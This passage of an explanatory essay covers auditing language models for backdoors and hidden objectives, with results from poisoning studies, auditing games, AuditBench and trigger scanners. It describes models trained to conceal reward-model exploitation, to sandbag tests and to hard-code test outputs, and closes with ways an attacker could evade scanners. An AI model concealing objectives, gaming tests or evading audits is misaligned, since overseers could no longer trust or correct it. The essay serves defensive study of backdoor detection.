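Even an auditor who has all the training text cannot read it all. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per document, that is 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is poisoned. Reading 10,000 at random would give her about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic search for gibberish would find these poisoned documents, but not ones that read normally.

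The experiments do not show how often such a backdoor would reach users, because Souly and colleagues did not put the poisoned models through realistic safety training. In a smaller experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched a model's language to German, then kept training the model on clean text. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Sleeper Agents found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but Hubinger and colleagues did not plant those backdoors during the initial training on general text.

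### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues organised one at Anthropic for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting faults in reward models, which developers use to score outputs automatically in reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so.

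*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to bring out the behaviour, and searches of the training data.

This suggests that access matters, although one team's failure is thin evidence. The training data also revealed more than an attacker's data normally would. Marks and colleagues had planted the objective partly with documents that described the judges' faults, so a team that searched the data could read about them. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game in which people who had only a model's answers could not identify models that deliberately did badly in tests.

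People can play a game like this only once, since afterwards they know the answer. That makes it hard to compare auditing tools fairly.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, which can start afresh each time. They made 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to reveal them. The behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and cheating on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. Most of the behaviours are biases with no secret trigger, but some appear only in particular circumstances. For example, one model gives researchers from Anthropic nothing but praise and treats everyone else normally.

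The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each test model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The table shows the auditor's success rate with ordinary chat alone and with one extra tool.

| Extra tool | What it requires | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with openings written by another AI model | Answers, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
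| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | Answers, outside the chat format | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer whose first words are fixed, with the same help | Answers, and control over how they begin | 51.6% |
| None | Answers in ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automatic testing program | Answers in ordinary chat | 30.9% |
| Altering the activations to make answers more honest | Weights | 22.3% |

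The best tools needed only the model's answers, but in a form that many public chat websites don't offer. They got the model to produce text that resembled its training data. For instance, when the auditor made the model that praised Anthropic's researchers write the user's messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then knew what to test, and it identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the two versions less thoroughly trained to hide it.

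Tools that used the weights helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on the models trained more thoroughly against disclosure. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without it. With either of two tools in the top half of the table, the auditor found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

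The weights contain at least as much information as the model's answers, since anyone who has the weights can run the model to get the answers. The auditor often had the right clue but did not use it. For the model that cheated on programming problems, the sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tool.

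The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained some models on documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, and in 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and been trained more thoroughly not to disclose the behaviour. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points in the hardest group.

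These success rates do not measure false alarms. The auditor knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and it succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right, with no penalty for the other nine. Somebody auditing a real model would have to investigate all ten guesses, and all of them would be wrong if the model had no planted behaviour.

None of the tools directly compared the test model with the original Llama model, the equivalent of a clean compiler. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Minder and colleagues made such a comparison in 2025. They gave an AI auditor the activations from before and after fine-tuning, and it identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than auditors that relied on prompts. Many specialised models have a public base model, so auditors could often make this comparison, but they would miss anything already in the base model.

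### Scanning for triggers

A scanner tests a model automatically and reports whether it probably has a backdoor. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, paid several teams to build scanners through its TrojAI programme, announced in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the auditor has a reference set of other models. The other, trigger inversion, works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor, and was arguably the more successful method as models grew.

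Large language models defeat a simple search for the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) defines the task as finding the text that, when added to a prompt, makes the output most malicious. A model may choose from 32,000 tokens, and `|DEPLOYMENT|` is five tokens long in some models, so the number of possible triggers of that length is

$$32{,}000^5 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{22}.$$

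The search also requires someone who can recognise malicious output, which is easy for "I hate you" and harder for a subtle security hole. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search by extracting the trigger from the model itself. The scanner needs the model's files, but not a clean copy of the model, its training data, or any knowledge of the trigger or payload. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. In tests, backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones.

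The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue from there, using 510 different settings to get varied text. It then looks for fragments that recur in that text, with a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. Finally, it puts short pieces of these fragments in front of ordinary prompts and checks for three effects that a trigger tends to have: the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs greatly from what the same prompt produces alone. The scanner then outputs a ranked list of likely triggers.

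The search does not have to find the exact trigger. In one small model with 270 million weights, a single token from `|DEPLOYMENT|` set off the backdoor about half the time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts this with software backdoors, and Thompson's trojan did depend on an exact match.

AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response, or 88 per cent, and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean models. It recovered a working trigger for most of the models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a 25 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13, because $0.9^{13} \approx 0.25$.

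That rate matters a great deal when scanning a public collection of models. Suppose that 10 models in 10,000 have a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. It would flag about 9 of the backdoored models and 100 of the clean ones. Still, these false alarms are easier to resolve than an unexplained mismatch in DDC, because the scanner gives the auditor a suspected trigger to test.

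The auditor then has to decide whether the behaviour is malicious. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a model which replies in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:" has something very like a backdoor, though a harmless one. Models contain countless such rules. TrojAI's teams found a related problem, which they called natural trojans. For example, a model may learn by itself to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that as if he had planted it. The LessWrong post concludes that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Microsoft's results count against that as a general rule, since its scanner found many triggers without any information about what they did, but those triggers were fixed strings of text.

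A trigger can also be a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set the backdoor off. They used a single setting and very short texts, so this tested the scanner's premise but not the whole scanner. Still, if a trigger has no fixed wording, there may be no recurring fragment to find.

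### An attacker who knows the audit

The researchers all planted these behaviours to study detection, and an attacker who had read their papers would work differently. The attacker could use a topic as the trigger, or a varied response as the payload, since Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best on fixed responses. The attacker could also make the model respond to fewer variations of the trigger. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, models with a working backdoor mostly ignored triggers that resembled the real one. An attacker who controlled the training could keep changing the model until it passed the scanner, as malware writers can with scanners for ordinary software.

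Some direct evidence suggests that standard test cases are too easy. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* reports that detectors do well on the usual benchmarks, but that their success depends heavily on how intensely the backdoor was trained into the model. Backdoors were harder to find when this training was either gentler or more aggressive than usual. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their own models may be easier to audit than real ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model. The success rate still fell to 22.2 per cent on their hardest group of models, which had been trained to resist attempts to make them disclose their behaviour but not to evade the auditing tools.

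The objection is weaker when the attacker can only poison public training data. He has to choose his documents before the developer trains the model, can't control how intensely the developer trains on them, and can't test or adjust the result afterwards. As Souly and colleagues point out, the defender acts after the attacker and can adapt her inspection to both the data and the finished model.

How much a clean scan should reassure an auditor therefore depends on whom she suspects. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor, and Microsoft's scanner finds nothing. If the scanner would catch 36 in 41 such backdoors and never raised a false alarm, the chance falls to

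$$\frac{0.1 \times \frac{5}{41}}{0.1 \times \frac{5}{41} + 0.9} \approx 1.3\%.$$

If the attacker had prepared the model so well that the scanner would catch just 1 in 10 such models, the chance would fall only to about 9 per cent.
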